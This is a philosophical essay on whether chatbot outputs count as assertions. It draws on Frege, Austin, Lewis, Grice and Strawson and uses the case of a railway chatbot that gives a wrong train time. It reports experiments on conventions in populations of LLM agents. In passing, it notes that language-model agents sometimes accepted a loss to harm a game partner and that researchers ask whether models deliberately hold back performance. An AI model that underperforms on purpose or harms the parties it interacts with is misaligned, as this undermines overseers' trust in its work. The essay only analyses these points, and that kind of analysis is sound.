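# Assertion by Artificial Agents: Conventions, Constitutive Norms and Social Practice

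## What makes a sentence a claim

Assertion is the act of claiming that something is so. A doctor giving a diagnosis makes an assertion, and so does a stranger remarking on the weather. Philosophers of language call assertion a speech act, which is something a person does by meaning something with words. Asking, ordering, warning and promising are also speech acts, but many philosophers regard assertion as the central one. They disagree about what makes an uttered sentence a claim. This disagreement is older than computing, but chatbots are a new and awkward case.

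A passenger asks the chatbot on a railway company's website about the evening service, and it replies, "The last train to Leeds leaves at 23:10." The last train actually leaves at 22:40, so the passenger misses it and spends the night in a hotel. Did anyone claim that the last train leaves at 23:10? The chatbot produced the sentence, but perhaps a program can't claim anything, any more than a stopped clock can. The company might have made the claim, since it put the chatbot on its website, but no employee wrote the sentence or saw it before the passenger did. Another candidate is the firm that trained the underlying language model, but it may know nothing about trains to Leeds. Or perhaps nobody claimed anything, and the passenger merely acted as if someone had.

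Whether a chatbot's sentence counts as a claim affects who is responsible if it is mistaken. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating a chatbot as someone else's proxy leaves no responsible speaker. Responsibility then seems to fall on the chatbot itself, which Löhr regards as a dilemma. Either chatbots do not speak at all and people are badly mistaken about their output, or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

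### Content and force

The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the content of a sentence from its force, a distinction that every later account needs. Content is what a sentence expresses, whether or not anyone claims it. Force is what a speaker does with that content, such as claiming it, asking about it or ordering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* illustrates the distinction with the sentence "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." Someone who says this claims that rain brings out the salesmen, but not that it is raining. They have uttered the words "it is raining" with their usual meaning, yet they may have no opinion about the weather.

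In *Function and Concept*, a lecture of 1891, Frege argued that we must separate the content of a sentence from the act of asserting it, because otherwise nobody could express a mere supposition. In his logical notation, "2 + 3 = 5" asserts nothing until he adds a special vertical stroke at the front. His later essay on negation gives the example of a court, which reasons that if the accused was not in Berlin at the time of the murder, he did not commit it; that he was not in Berlin; and that he therefore did not commit it. The inference works only if "he was not in Berlin" has the same content both times, but the court asserts it only the second time. If the phrase "it is false that" always carried assertive force, Frege argues, nobody could use it inside an if-clause, and the court could no longer draw its conclusion in the same way.

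The question "Does the last train to Leeds leave at 23:10?" and the statement "The last train to Leeds leaves at 23:10" have the same content, but the question adds a request and the statement adds a claim. Frege (1918), in *Der Gedanke*, accordingly distinguishes grasping a thought (thinking), recognising that it is true (judging) and making that recognition known (asserting). He also noticed that adding the word "true" does not turn a thought into an assertion. Like the shorter sentence, "It is true that the last train leaves at 23:10" can go in an if-clause, where the speaker does not assert it. The same goes for "I hereby claim that". Extra words add content, but a speaker still has to use the longer sentence to make a claim. The wording of a chatbot's output, however emphatic, therefore cannot settle by itself whether anyone has made a claim.

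### Saying, doing and causing

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin made force a subject of study in its own right. In *How To Do Things with Words*, he separates three levels at which a speaker acts. Suppose a ticket clerk, rather than a chatbot, tells the passenger that the last train to Leeds leaves at 23:10.

The locutionary act is the act of saying something. The clerk makes sounds that are English words in a grammatical order, and uses them with a definite sense and reference, so that "Leeds" stands for a particular city. The illocutionary act is what the clerk does in saying it. With the same words, the clerk may be informing the passenger, or warning a passenger who looks inclined to linger. The perlocutionary act is what the clerk brings about by saying it, which here is convincing the passenger, who orders dessert. Austin offers a rough test for telling the last two apart. A speaker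 can make an illocutionary act explicit by saying "I warn you that" or "I argue that", but nobody can convince a person by saying "I convince you that".

In the railway case, the effects on the passenger prove little about whether anything was asserted. Austin observes that one can settle whether a man was arguing without asking whether he convinced anybody. The passenger's false belief and night in the hotel are perlocutionary effects. A stopped station clock could also have caused them, though few people would say that the clock had claimed anything.

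Austin also divides the locutionary level into steps. In his view, a monkey that makes a noise exactly like "go" has not uttered a word, and a person who reads out a Latin sentence without knowing what it means has uttered words but has not used them to say anything. English reflects this difference in reported speech. "He said 'The cat is on the mat'" reports only the words, while "He said that the cat was on the mat" reports words used with a sense and a reference. A passenger who complains to the company could write that the chatbot displayed certain words, that it said that the last train leaves at 23:10, or that it told them so. Each wording attributes more to the machine than the one before, and people move from one to the next without noticing.

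### Sentences that nobody claims

A competent speaker can say a meaningful declarative sentence aloud without making a claim. Frege compares assertions on stage to stage thunder and stage fights, which only appear to be real. An actor playing a part does not assert the lines, and does not lie even when convinced that a line is false.

Outside fiction, too, people can utter a sentence without asserting it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, someone testing a microphone in a windowless room says "It's raining", and it is in fact raining outside. The tester has said something true without asserting it. Green, in *Assertion and Convention*, calls such cases acts of speech that are not speech acts, and includes rehearsing one's lines among them. A sleepwalker who mumbles "It's raining outside" makes no assertion either.

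Suppose a parrot has learned to squawk "It's raining" whenever it rains. Its squawk may be reliable, and a listener could sensibly reach for an umbrella, but the parrot does not know what the words mean. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, add ants that by luck trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The ants do not understand the sentence either, nor are they trying to produce speech.

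These examples fail to be claims for different reasons. The actor and the microphone tester can make claims but are not making one now, whereas the parrot never could. A sceptic who compares the chatbot to a parrot is saying that it lacks an ability, probably understanding, and would have to concede the point if it turned out to understand trains and times. Evidence of understanding would not count against comparing the chatbot to an actor, because an actor understands every word. Evidence that the sentence about the 23:10 was not part of a performance would count against that comparison.

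### The marks of a flat-out claim

The plainest assertions are those that answer a request for information in so many words, as the clerk's did. Three ordinary marks set them apart from the actor's lines. A flat-out assertion invites belief: the speaker offers the content for the hearer to take as true, and not just to consider or enjoy. It also presents the speaker as believing what they say, whether or not they do. Liars depend on this. It also explains why "The last train leaves at 23:10, but I don't believe that it does" sounds so odd, even though both halves could be true together. (Philosophers call the oddity Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore.)

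A flat-out assertion is at fault if it is false, and somebody ought to correct it. The speaker need not be to blame, since a clerk who gives the wrong time may have read it from a misprinted timetable. If someone says "It's raining" to test a microphone while the sun is shining, the sentence is false, but no one has grounds for complaint. Austin similarly held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin*, that the typical faults of meaningful words as such are vagueness and obscurity, and that judgements of truth and falsity most naturally concern the act a person performs with them.

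Weaker relatives of assertion have these marks only in part. Green points out that a sheer guess is still right or wrong, but the person making it need not believe it or give a reason for it. A conjecture calls for some justification if a hearer challenges it, and an assertion calls for a strong one. The chatbot's reply had no "perhaps" or "at a guess", so it looks like a flat-out assertion. It clearly invites belief and is at fault as an answer about train times. The middle mark is harder to place because it requires someone whom the sentence presents as believing it, and the candidates are a program and a company.

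The marks help to pick out assertions without explaining them. What lies underneath is the matter of five rival answers:

- A convention turns the sentence into a claim, a convention being a regularity in a group's behaviour that serves a common interest and has an alternative that would have served it as well, like driving on the left.
- The speaker's intention does it, typically an intention that the hearer should come to believe the content and should recognise that the speaker wants this.
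- A constitutive norm does it, that is, a rule such as "assert only what you know" that defines the act, much as the rules of chess define chess.
- The speaker's commitment does it: to claim something is to become liable to defend it if challenged or else withdraw it.
- Recognition does it, so that an utterance becomes a claim when an audience takes it as one.

### From base model to chatbot

Several later arguments apply to only one stage in the making of a chatbot. A developer first trains a neural network on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which produces a base model. Given the words "The last train to Leeds leaves at", a base model continues with something likely, perhaps a plausible time or perhaps the next line of a detective story, since its training text contained both sorts of writing. The developer then trains the model further, on examples of good replies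 and on people's ratings of its own replies, to make highly rated kinds of reply more probable. Some of this training rewards correctness, or groundedness, which means that a reply is supported by a source such as a timetable. In *AI assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a base model's outputs lack a descriptive function, the function of being true or informative, but that suitable further training can supply one. In the last stage, deployment, the railway company obtains access to the trained model, writes standing instructions for it, perhaps connects it to timetable data, and puts the finished chatbot on its website under the company's name. Arguments for holding the company to the 23:10 rely on this last stage, while arguments that the chatbot itself made a claim have to rely mostly on its training.

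### Why the question is live

Some philosophers think even simple machines make assertions of a kind. Williams and Bayne mention Arora's account, on which talking clocks and thermometers assert things by proxy. They themselves give three reasons for taking seriously the idea that chatbots make claims of their own. They do not offer these reasons as proof, and they conclude only that chatbots engage in "proto-assertion", an act that has some features of assertion or has those features only to a degree.

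One reason to think that chatbots make claims is that their function is to inform people. Their outputs are informative often enough for people to keep using them, which is part of why the chatbots continue to exist. A railway company would soon switch off a chatbot whose train times were no better than chance. Many philosophers hold that assertion aims at truth, so having this function seems to support the view that chatbots assert. But it isn't enough by itself, because a departure board also has the function of informing passengers, and it is doubtful that the board claims anything.

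Chatbots also change mode. The railway's chatbot can ask which station the passenger is leaving from, recommend an earlier train, warn of engineering works and, on request, make up a story about a night train to Leeds. No one would mind a wrong departure time in the story. Williams and Bayne note that researchers who worry about "hallucination", the output of falsehoods presented as facts, assume that some outputs present things as facts and others do not. That is a difference of force, or at least users and researchers treat it as one. But an actor can play a character who asks, warns and states, so the range of modes does not rule out that the whole exchange is make-believe.

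The remaining reason is how chatbots behave after making a statement. People expect someone who makes a claim to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain the grounds for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later and retract it if it proves unsupported. Suppose the passenger objects that a friend's phone shows 22:40. The chatbot may cite the timetable page behind its answer, or it may look again, apologise and give the right time. Williams and Bayne judge that advanced chatbots meet all four expectations to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly, but they do not infer from this behaviour alone that chatbots make assertions. The behaviour does distinguish chatbots from the departure board and the parrot. But a program that abandoned correct and incorrect times alike whenever a passenger sounded doubtful would apologise in the same way, so the passenger can't tell from one such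 exchange which kind of program the chatbot is.

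## Whether convention turns a sentence into a claim

The Oxford philosophers J. L. Austin and Michael Dummett thought that claiming is conventional, like driving on the left or calling a certain city "Leeds". On their view, a speaker makes a claim by uttering the right sort of sentence in the right circumstances, much as a bridge player bids by saying "two hearts". If they are right, the passenger who missed the train can tell whether the chatbot made a claim by looking at the sentence and its setting, without considering what goes on inside the program. Judging this view requires an account of what a convention is, and most philosophers start from the one in David Lewis's *Convention* (1969).

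### Lewis's definition

Conventions cannot all be agreements, since, as Bertrand Russell pointed out, elders without speech could hardly have met to decide what to call a cow. Lewis wanted to explain how conventions can arise without discussion, and he based his account on coordination problems, in which people can match their actions in several ways that benefit everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and like two restaurants equally. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they don't, and neither restaurant has a feature that gives them a reason to choose it over the other.

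Suppose a problem like this keeps recurring in a population. A regularity in its members' behaviour is a convention, by Lewis's definition, if it meets these conditions:

- Everyone conforms to it. In Britain, everyone drives on the left.
- Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
- Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Drivers all want to avoid collisions.
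- Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do. If the others keep left, nobody wants a lone driver on the right.
- There is an incompatible alternative that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, provided that at least all but one followed it. Keeping right would do just as well.
- All of this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

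The alternative is what makes a convention arbitrary. Everybody eats, but eating isn't a convention, since nothing else would serve instead.

Critics have attacked almost every clause of Lewis's definition of convention. Lewis allowed for occasional exceptions, but Margaret Gilbert describes a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes although few people still send them. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. He argues that the language is still conventional, so an alternative has to exist, but nobody has to know about it. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the requirement that conventions be common knowledge. These disputes matter for machines because it would be unfair to require of a program something that people can do without.

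### A game with two lamps

Lewis used the same idea to explain how a signal can acquire a meaning. Suppose the last train is equally likely to be at platform 1 or platform 2. A guard can see which platform it is at, but a porter can't. The guard can show a red lamp or a green one, and the porter has to open the gate to one of the platforms. The guard and the porter each get a payoff of 1 if the porter opens the gate to the train's platform, and 0 otherwise.

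Each of them has four possible plans. The expected payoff for a pair of plans is half of what they get when the train is at platform 1 plus half of what they get when it is at platform 2:

| Guard's plan | Porter: red → gate 1, green → gate 2 | Porter: red → gate 2, green → gate 1 | Porter: always gate 1 | Porter: always gate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 → red, platform 2 → green | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
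| Platform 1 → green, platform 2 → red | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always green | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two of the sixteen combinations yield 1, and Lewis calls them signalling systems. Red goes with platform 1 in one and with platform 2 in the other. If the guard ignores the platform or the porter ignores the lamp, they do no better than guessing.

Either signalling system can be a convention. Once the guard and the porter are using one, neither wants to change plans alone, since the payoff would fall to 1/2 or 0, yet the other system would have worked equally well. If both ignore the signals, changing plans alone makes no difference to the payoff. They therefore have no preference for conforming, so ignoring the signals is not a convention by Lewis's definition.

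Lewis thought that people could arrive at a signalling system without discussing it first. They settle on whichever option stands out, and precedent then makes it stand out more. Brian Skyrms showed that in some signalling games no option needs to stand out. In his models, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, plans that do better than average spread through a population, which almost always ends up with a signalling system. The mix of plans it started with determines which system it gets.

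So a red lamp can come to carry information by convention, but the convention leaves open whether the guard who shows it is claiming that the train is at platform 1 or telling the porter to open gate 1. The payoffs are the same either way. Lewis suggested that a signal is more like a statement if it leaves the porter to work out what to do, and more like an order if the guard has already worked that out. In this game neither of them has anything to work out, so the signal has something like a content but no definite force as a statement or an order.

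### Truthfulness and trust

In *Languages and Language* (1975), Lewis extends the account to whole languages. He treats a language as a function that pairs sentences with contents, and English is one of infinitely many such functions. He argues that a convention of truthfulness and trust in a language makes it the language of a particular population. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his definitions, people are truthful in a language if they utter a sentence only when they believe what it means in that language, and trusting if they believe what the sentences they hear mean in it. A ticket clerk who is truthful in English says "The last train to Leeds leaves at 23:10" only if the clerk believes that it does, and a trusting passenger who hears this comes to believe it too. Believing that the others are truthful and trusting gives each person a reason to be so as well.

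In 1969 Lewis required only truthfulness, and Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, wonders whether there was any good reason for adding trust. In the lamp example, the guard shows the right lamp because the porter will act on it, regardless of what other guards do. This suggests a reason for the change, which is that speakers need to coordinate with hearers rather than with each other.

If truthfulness is a convention, some other regularity should have worked equally well, but universal lying wouldn't. Lewis considered this objection and agreed that truthfulness as such is not a convention. The convention is truthfulness *in English*, and the alternative is truthfulness in some other language, such as Welsh.

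This reply helps to separate two claims. The first is that word meanings are conventional, so that "Leeds" could have named a different city. Most philosophers accept this, although Noam Chomsky and Donald Davidson doubt that convention explains much about language. The second is that asserting is conventional, so that speakers turn a meaningful sentence into a claim by following a convention. Lewis's argument supports the first claim but not the second, because in every alternative he considers, people still say what they believe and believe what others tell them. A traveller who asks about the last train can get an assertion in Cardiff or in Calais, even though the words differ.

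### The case for conventional force

Austin believed that all illocutionary acts, including assertion, are conventional. His evidence was that speakers can make such acts explicit with a formula like "I argue that". This evidence is weaker than it looks. The formula is a conventional device for announcing some acts, but people might be able to perform those acts without any such device.

Dummett's *Truth* (1959) compares truth with winning at chess. A person could know which final positions count as wins for White and which for Black without knowing that the players are trying to win, but would not then understand chess. Similarly, a person could know exactly when each English sentence is true without knowing that speakers who utter declarative sentences are supposed to utter true ones. A list of what the sentences mean therefore leaves out what people do with them, and Dummett thought that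 convention settles this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his later view, convention assigns declarative sentences to assertion, interrogatives to questions, and imperatives to commands and requests.

Dummett also wanted to avoid Frege's view that assertion is the outward sign of an inner act of judging. A clerk who gives a departure time while thinking about something else has still told the passenger something. If using a public form of words in a public setting is enough for assertion, we don't need to look for an inner judgement to decide whether a clerk or a chatbot has asserted something.

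However, making a claim does not *require* the declarative form. P. F. Strawson objected that ordinary warnings and similar acts need no special convention, and Robert Stainton offers evidence from fragments. Someone watching a car can say "very fast" and assert that it is very fast. Stainton argues on linguistic grounds that not all such phrases are full sentences with words left out. Rhetorical questions also work as assertions. A conventionalist could add conventions for fragments and rhetorical questions, but the list would get long, and people seem to understand new cases without relying on it.

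### Davidson's actor

Davidson argued that following a convention is not *enough* to make a claim either. His argument runs as follows:

1. If convention turns sentences into claims, then there is some conventional sign, such as the declarative mood, whose use is enough to make an utterance a claim.
2. Anyone who knows the language can produce a conventional sign at will.
3. Actors and jokers have a reason to produce it, since they often want to sound exactly like people who are making claims.
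4. When they produce it on stage or in jest, they claim nothing.
5. Therefore no conventional sign is enough to make an utterance a claim.

In Davidson's best-known example, an actor in a scene about a fire shouts "Fire!" and, following the script, insists that he means it. When a real fire breaks out in the theatre, he shouts the same words with the same insistence, and the audience stays seated. A special sign for real assertions would not help the actor, because the playwright would have put it in the script. Davidson also had deceivers in mind, but they do not support his argument, since a liar does make a claim.

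A conventionalist can reply that a convention may depend on circumstances as well as on a sign. Two actors who exchange vows on stage do not get married, though marriage is conventional, because the convention covers only vows made in certain circumstances, with a licence and an authorised official. In the same way, perhaps a declarative sentence makes a claim by convention except on a stage, in a novel or in some other recognised setting. This explains why the actor makes no claim, and it shows that Davidson's opening premise is too simple. But it doesn't explain why someone who tells a deadpan joke over dinner makes no claim, since the joker uses the same words, in the same room, as a neighbour who is speaking in earnest. The two seem to differ in what each is trying to do, and nobody has described a convention that settles that.

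A more cautious conventionalist treats the sign as only a default, so hearers may presume that a declarative sentence is a claim unless something indicates otherwise. Max Kölbel has defended conventional force against Davidson. A good argument for the default view is that speakers can also use any word ironically or in code, yet few people conclude that words have no conventional meanings. I think Davidson has no answer to this version, but it is a much weaker view, since what hearers presume can be mistaken.

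Under this default, the passenger was entitled to presume that the chatbot's reply was someone's claim. The reply was a declarative sentence that answered a question on a page where people look up trains, and nothing suggested a joke or a story. But the default applies to speakers' utterances, and whether the chatbot is a speaker is part of the dispute.

### Which clauses a program could meet

The chatbot may at least be a party to the conventions of English. It conforms to them, usually better than its users do. English also has an alternative, since the same training on French text would have produced a program that wrote French. It is less clear whether the chatbot satisfies the clause about expectations. A language model predicts what people are likely to write, and its replies change with what its user has just said, so it has something that functions partly as an expectation.

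The main difficulty in applying Lewis's account to chatbots is that it requires speakers to have certain preferences and reasons. Lewis's speakers conform because others do, and would rather conform than not. A chatbot conforms because its developer trained it on text by people who conformed. If everyone else began using "leaves" to mean "arrives" tomorrow, a human speaker would soon follow, but a chatbot would follow only if a conversation alerted it to the change or it was trained further. The requirement of common knowledge looks even harder for a chatbot to meet, though if Binmore and Moore are right, people don't need common knowledge either.

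Ruth Millikan's account of convention requires much less. For her, a pattern is conventional if people reproduce it and it spreads partly because of precedent, not only because it works better than the alternatives. This can be true even if most people don't conform to the pattern and nobody knows anything about anyone else's preferences. Reproducing a pattern means copying it in such a way that a different original would have led to a different copy. Language models fit this description almost perfectly. Even a base model, trained only to predict text, puts the words "The last train to Leeds leaves at" in that order because earlier writers did.

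But an actor also reproduces the pattern, and so does a base model continuing a detective story. Millikan thinks declaratives stay in use because they give hearers true beliefs often enough for speakers and hearers to continue the practice. This gives the pattern a purpose, but a particular copy can still serve a different one. On her account, a program can easily use conventional forms, so its use of them is poor evidence that it is claiming anything.

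### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Lewis's definition of convention applies to populations, and a single chatbot is not a population. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports experiments on populations of 24 agents, all running on the same language model. The agents played a "naming game". In each encounter, two agents drawn at random each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent saw a record of its last five encounters. Its instructions told it to maximise its own points and did not mention a wider population, and the scoring rewarded agreement only within a pair.

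With each of the four models tested, the whole population came to use a single letter. All but the oldest model, Llama 2, did so within 15 rounds of play across the population. Agents also reached agreement in populations of 200 and when choosing from all 26 letters.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In one test with only Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose Q 49.2% of the time at first. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 84.8% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. Asymmetries like this one added up and made M more likely to win. Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents that always used the losing letter had to be added to overturn an established choice. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the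 model and the letter.

These populations had two features of a convention in Lewis's sense, since their behaviour was regular and the agents adjusted to what their partners had done. Lewis also requires a preference for matching, which here came from the experimenters. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, make this their main criticism. By their own behavioural definition the shared letter counts as a norm, since the agents reward and penalise one another and different runs end with different letters. But because the instructions supplied what was at stake, they argue, the result shows that language models can sustain a norm when given a stake, and leaves open which norms they would form without one. Even the supplied preference was unreliable, as Ashery and colleagues report that agents sometimes accepted a loss to harm their partner.

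Whether the clause about an alternative is met depends on the size of the group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history, and used those probabilities to simulate much larger populations. As populations grew, one word won more often, and above a certain size it won every time the population reached agreement. The threshold was as low as two agents for one pair of words and around ten thousand for another.

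Anagnou and Salge conclude that above the threshold the shared word is no longer a norm, because no other outcome is reachable from similar starting points. Lewis's definition is more lenient, requiring only that everyone would prefer the other word if nearly everyone used it, and in some of these cases a population that initially agreed on the losing word would have kept it. Burge's version is stricter. He holds that conventions arise by historical accident and not by psychological law, which would rule out a result that follows every time from the agents' built-in tendencies.

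Later experiments have mostly changed the set-up but still supplied the stake. For example, *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) places language models in networks of 16 and uses the same payoffs of 100 and −50.

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used a task closer to conversation and included human participants. One partner described an abstract figure and the other had to pick it out of a grid, over 50 rounds. Pairs of people improved from 81% correct to 93% and cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 agents improved from 56% to 99%, but still used 56 words per description. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, it was no more likely to reuse wording that had just worked than wording that had failed, so precedent had little influence on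 its wording. When instructed to write more as people do, GPT-5 favored wording that had worked and its descriptions became as short as human ones, but mixed pairs remained less accurate than pairs of people.

None of this is yet a practice of claiming. In the naming game, the letter M isn't about anything. An agent that chooses M can fail to match its partner, but it can't be wrong about the world, because the game contains no fact for the letter to get right or wrong. (The agents also had to give a reason for each choice, in English. Those reasons look far more like claims than the letters do, but the scoring ignored them, and the agents had learned how to write them in training.)

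Lewis's signalling game supplies the missing facts, and *From Signals to Structure* (2026) has language models play it. A sender sees which of several objects is the target, and a receiver has to identify it from an arbitrary signal. Even when the receiver succeeds, the signal could be describing the target or telling the receiver to pick it, as with the guard's lamp. The two sides may not even understand the signal alike, since *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes artificial agents that learned to coordinate while interpreting their signals differently. A population with a practice of claiming would need to treat putting something forward as true differently from ordering it, guessing it or playing with it. It would also need to treat a false claim as a mistake even when the claim happens to lead to success.

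The reply about the 23:10 is in a language whose speakers already do all this. Their conventions determine what the sentence means and entitle the passenger to presume that someone is claiming it. But the conventions do not make the sentence a claim, since someone joking could have used the same sentence in the same form.

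## Whether a claim needs an intention behind it

The deadpan joker and the neighbour who speaks in earnest are trying to affect their hearers in different ways, and the main rival to social accounts of assertion starts from this difference. It holds that a speaker claims something by speaking with a particular kind of intention, and that the conventions of English only help the hearer work out what that intention is.

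### Grice's three intentions

In *Meaning* (1957), Paul Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning. If a child's spots mean measles, one can't sensibly add that the child hasn't got measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, but one can sensibly add that the conductor made a mistake and it isn't. The rings also differ from the spots in that someone, the conductor, meant something by them.

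Grice asked what the conductor must intend. Wanting to produce a belief is not enough. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to suspect its owner, but doesn't tell the detective anything. Letting the audience see what one wants is not enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to know that he wants this, but the head would have convinced her however it reached her. Grice compares showing a husband a photograph of his wife with another man to drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would be evidence even if someone had left it in his room by accident. The drawing will persuade him only if he thinks the person who drew it is informing him rather than doodling.

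The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns Grice's conditions into a definition of assertion. A speaker asserts something to a hearer if the speaker intends:

1. that the hearer come to believe it;
2. that the hearer recognise this first intention;
3. that the hearer believe it at least partly because of that recognition.

A ticket clerk who says "The last train to Leeds leaves at 23:10" normally meets all three. The passenger can't see the timetable, and believes the clerk because the clerk is evidently trying to inform her. If the clerk is only practising an accent, the words give her no reason to believe anything. If the clerk silently turns the screen round to show her the timetable, the clerk lets her know the time without telling her, as in the photograph case.

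With the chatbot, it is hard to find anyone who meets even the first condition. The company wants passengers to believe the times its chatbot gives, but nobody there intended anyone to believe that the last train leaves at 23:10. Grice noticed a simpler version of this problem when he was inclined to say that a traffic light's change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but found it unnatural to say that the Corporation, the local authority, had meant this by it. He concluded only that there seemed to be "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". That is plausible for a traffic light, because someone fixed the meaning of each of its few signals in advance, but no one did this for the chatbot's answer.

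### Keeping the intentions in the open

In *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, Strawson (1964) showed that a speaker could have all three intentions without telling anyone anything. In a version of his example set in a station, a porter wants a passenger to believe that the last train leaves at 22:40, so he plants a handwritten note of the time where she will find it. He knows that she is watching him and that she thinks he hasn't noticed. She realises that he planted the note, but reasons that he wouldn't want her to believe it unless it were true, and so believes it, as he planned. But he hasn't *told* her the time, because part of the plan is hidden from her. Strawson added a fourth intention, that the hearer recognise the second one. A slyer porter could have all four and still not tell her the time, and adding a fifth leads to the same problem, with no obvious end to the series.

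Kent Bach and Robert Harnish (1979) replaced the series with one intention that refers to itself. They defined asserting something as expressing the belief that it is so and the intention that the hearer believe it. To express an attitude, in their sense, is to intend the hearer to take the utterance as a reason to think that one has the attitude, where the hearer fulfils the intention simply by recognising it. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected that nobody could grasp an intention that contains itself, because it becomes infinitely long when spelled out.

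The definition does cover speakers whom Grice's conditions exclude. A suspect who repeats his alibi to police who have stopped listening doesn't expect to convince them, but he still offers his words as a reason to think he believes what he says. The definition also covers liars, since a person can express a belief without having it.

By this definition, the clerk offers the sentence about the 23:10 as a reason to think that the clerk believes it and wants the passenger to believe it too. To make the same claim, the chatbot would have to intend to affect what the passenger thinks about the chatbot's beliefs and intentions. Bach and Harnish also hold that people who share a language presume that anyone who says something in it to someone else has a recognisable purpose of this kind. The passenger relied on this presumption. If Bach and Harnish are right, anyone who presumes that a declarative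 sentence is a claim is presuming that there is an intention behind it, and is mistaken if there isn't one.

### Telling and redoubling

Strawson's main target was Austin's doctrine that all illocutionary acts are conventional. Some clearly are, since nobody can marry a couple, give a batsman out or redouble at bridge without the rules and practices that create those acts. But someone who tells a skater "The ice over there is very thin" may be giving a warning, and Strawson thought this required no convention beyond those that give the words their meaning. "Don't go" can likewise be an entreaty without any ritual of entreating. He compared insisting on a convention to supposing that every love affair must follow the *Roman de la Rose*, a medieval poem about courtship.

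The two kinds of act can also fail in different ways. If a player says "redouble" when the rules allow it, and the table understands, the stakes go up, and only a breach of the rules could prevent this. A skater can understand a warning and skate on without breaking any rule. To succeed as a warning, it requires only that the speaker has an intention meant to be recognised and that the hearer recognises it, which Austin called "uptake". The same is true of telling a passenger when a train leaves.

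This matters for machines because redoubling can happen without an intention. Strawson allows that a player who says "redouble" without meaning to may still have redoubled. A bridge program can presumably redouble too, whatever is going on inside it. If telling were like redoubling, the chatbot could have told the passenger about the 23:10 just by producing the right words in the right place. Strawson adds that even in bridge such slips are exceptions to a practice in which players mean their bids. Most players would refuse another game with someone who kept making them.

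Strawson also describes cases in between. A person whose job is to give information may not care whether anyone accepts it, and may intend only to make it available. The person may even be the mouthpiece of another agency, whose general intentions the speaker does not share. Both descriptions fit a bored clerk, and they fit a railway chatbot better than Grice's conditions do. But someone must still intend to inform, and Strawson does not say how general the agency's intentions can be.

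### Gubelmann's argument from agency

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that language models have no intentions at all. His argument is short:

1. A speaker must be able to perform speech acts.
2. To perform a speech act is to act, which requires intentions.
3. Language models have no intentions.
4. Therefore language models are not speakers.

Philosophers of action widely accept that acting requires intentions, so most of the dispute is about the third premise. Gubelmann tests it by asking whether it makes sense to distinguish a machine that malfunctions from one that does the wrong thing on purpose. If a chatbot gives hopeless advice on hunting deer, he thinks it would be absurd to ask whether it was working perfectly and wanted to protect the deer. Similarly, in his view, a robot police officer can misread a number plate but can't deliberately write down the wrong number, as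 a human officer can.

The test is based on Immanuel Kant's distinction between mechanisms and organisms. A watch has only the purpose its maker gave it, whereas even a single-celled organism works to keep itself alive and therefore has a goal of its own. Gubelmann grants that language models organise themselves during training to a degree that no watch does. He also allows that some later machine might become a real agent, though he would then stop calling it artificial.

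However, a goal that came from outside can still be a goal. The clerk gives out train times because an employer requires it, and evolution gave the clerk the appetites that make wages attractive. Gubelmann can reply that the clerk has adopted the employer's goal, but a chatbot never adopts anything. His test doesn't establish this. Researchers now routinely ask whether a model that gave a bad answer could do no better or was holding back, and the question makes sense to them. If Gubelmann says that the model's reason for holding back also came from its training, he is no longer relying on the test, and his case depends entirely on the claim that only something like an organism can have goals.

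### Tiehen's argument from causation

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), avoids this dispute by taking no stand on whether models have intentions. He argues that they cannot have intentions *about minds*:

1. A system that learns only from statistical associations cannot come to understand causes, and language models are systems of this kind.
2. A theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states and use them to predict behaviour, is a theory about causes, for example that beliefs and desires together cause actions.
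3. Therefore language models have no theory of mind, and so no concept of belief or intention.
4. To assert something, a speaker needs an intention about the hearer's beliefs and about the hearer's recognition of that very intention.
5. Therefore language models cannot assert anything.

Tiehen admits that some philosophers reject the second and fourth premises. The first premise is the weakest. He takes it from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and mostly assumes it to see what follows.

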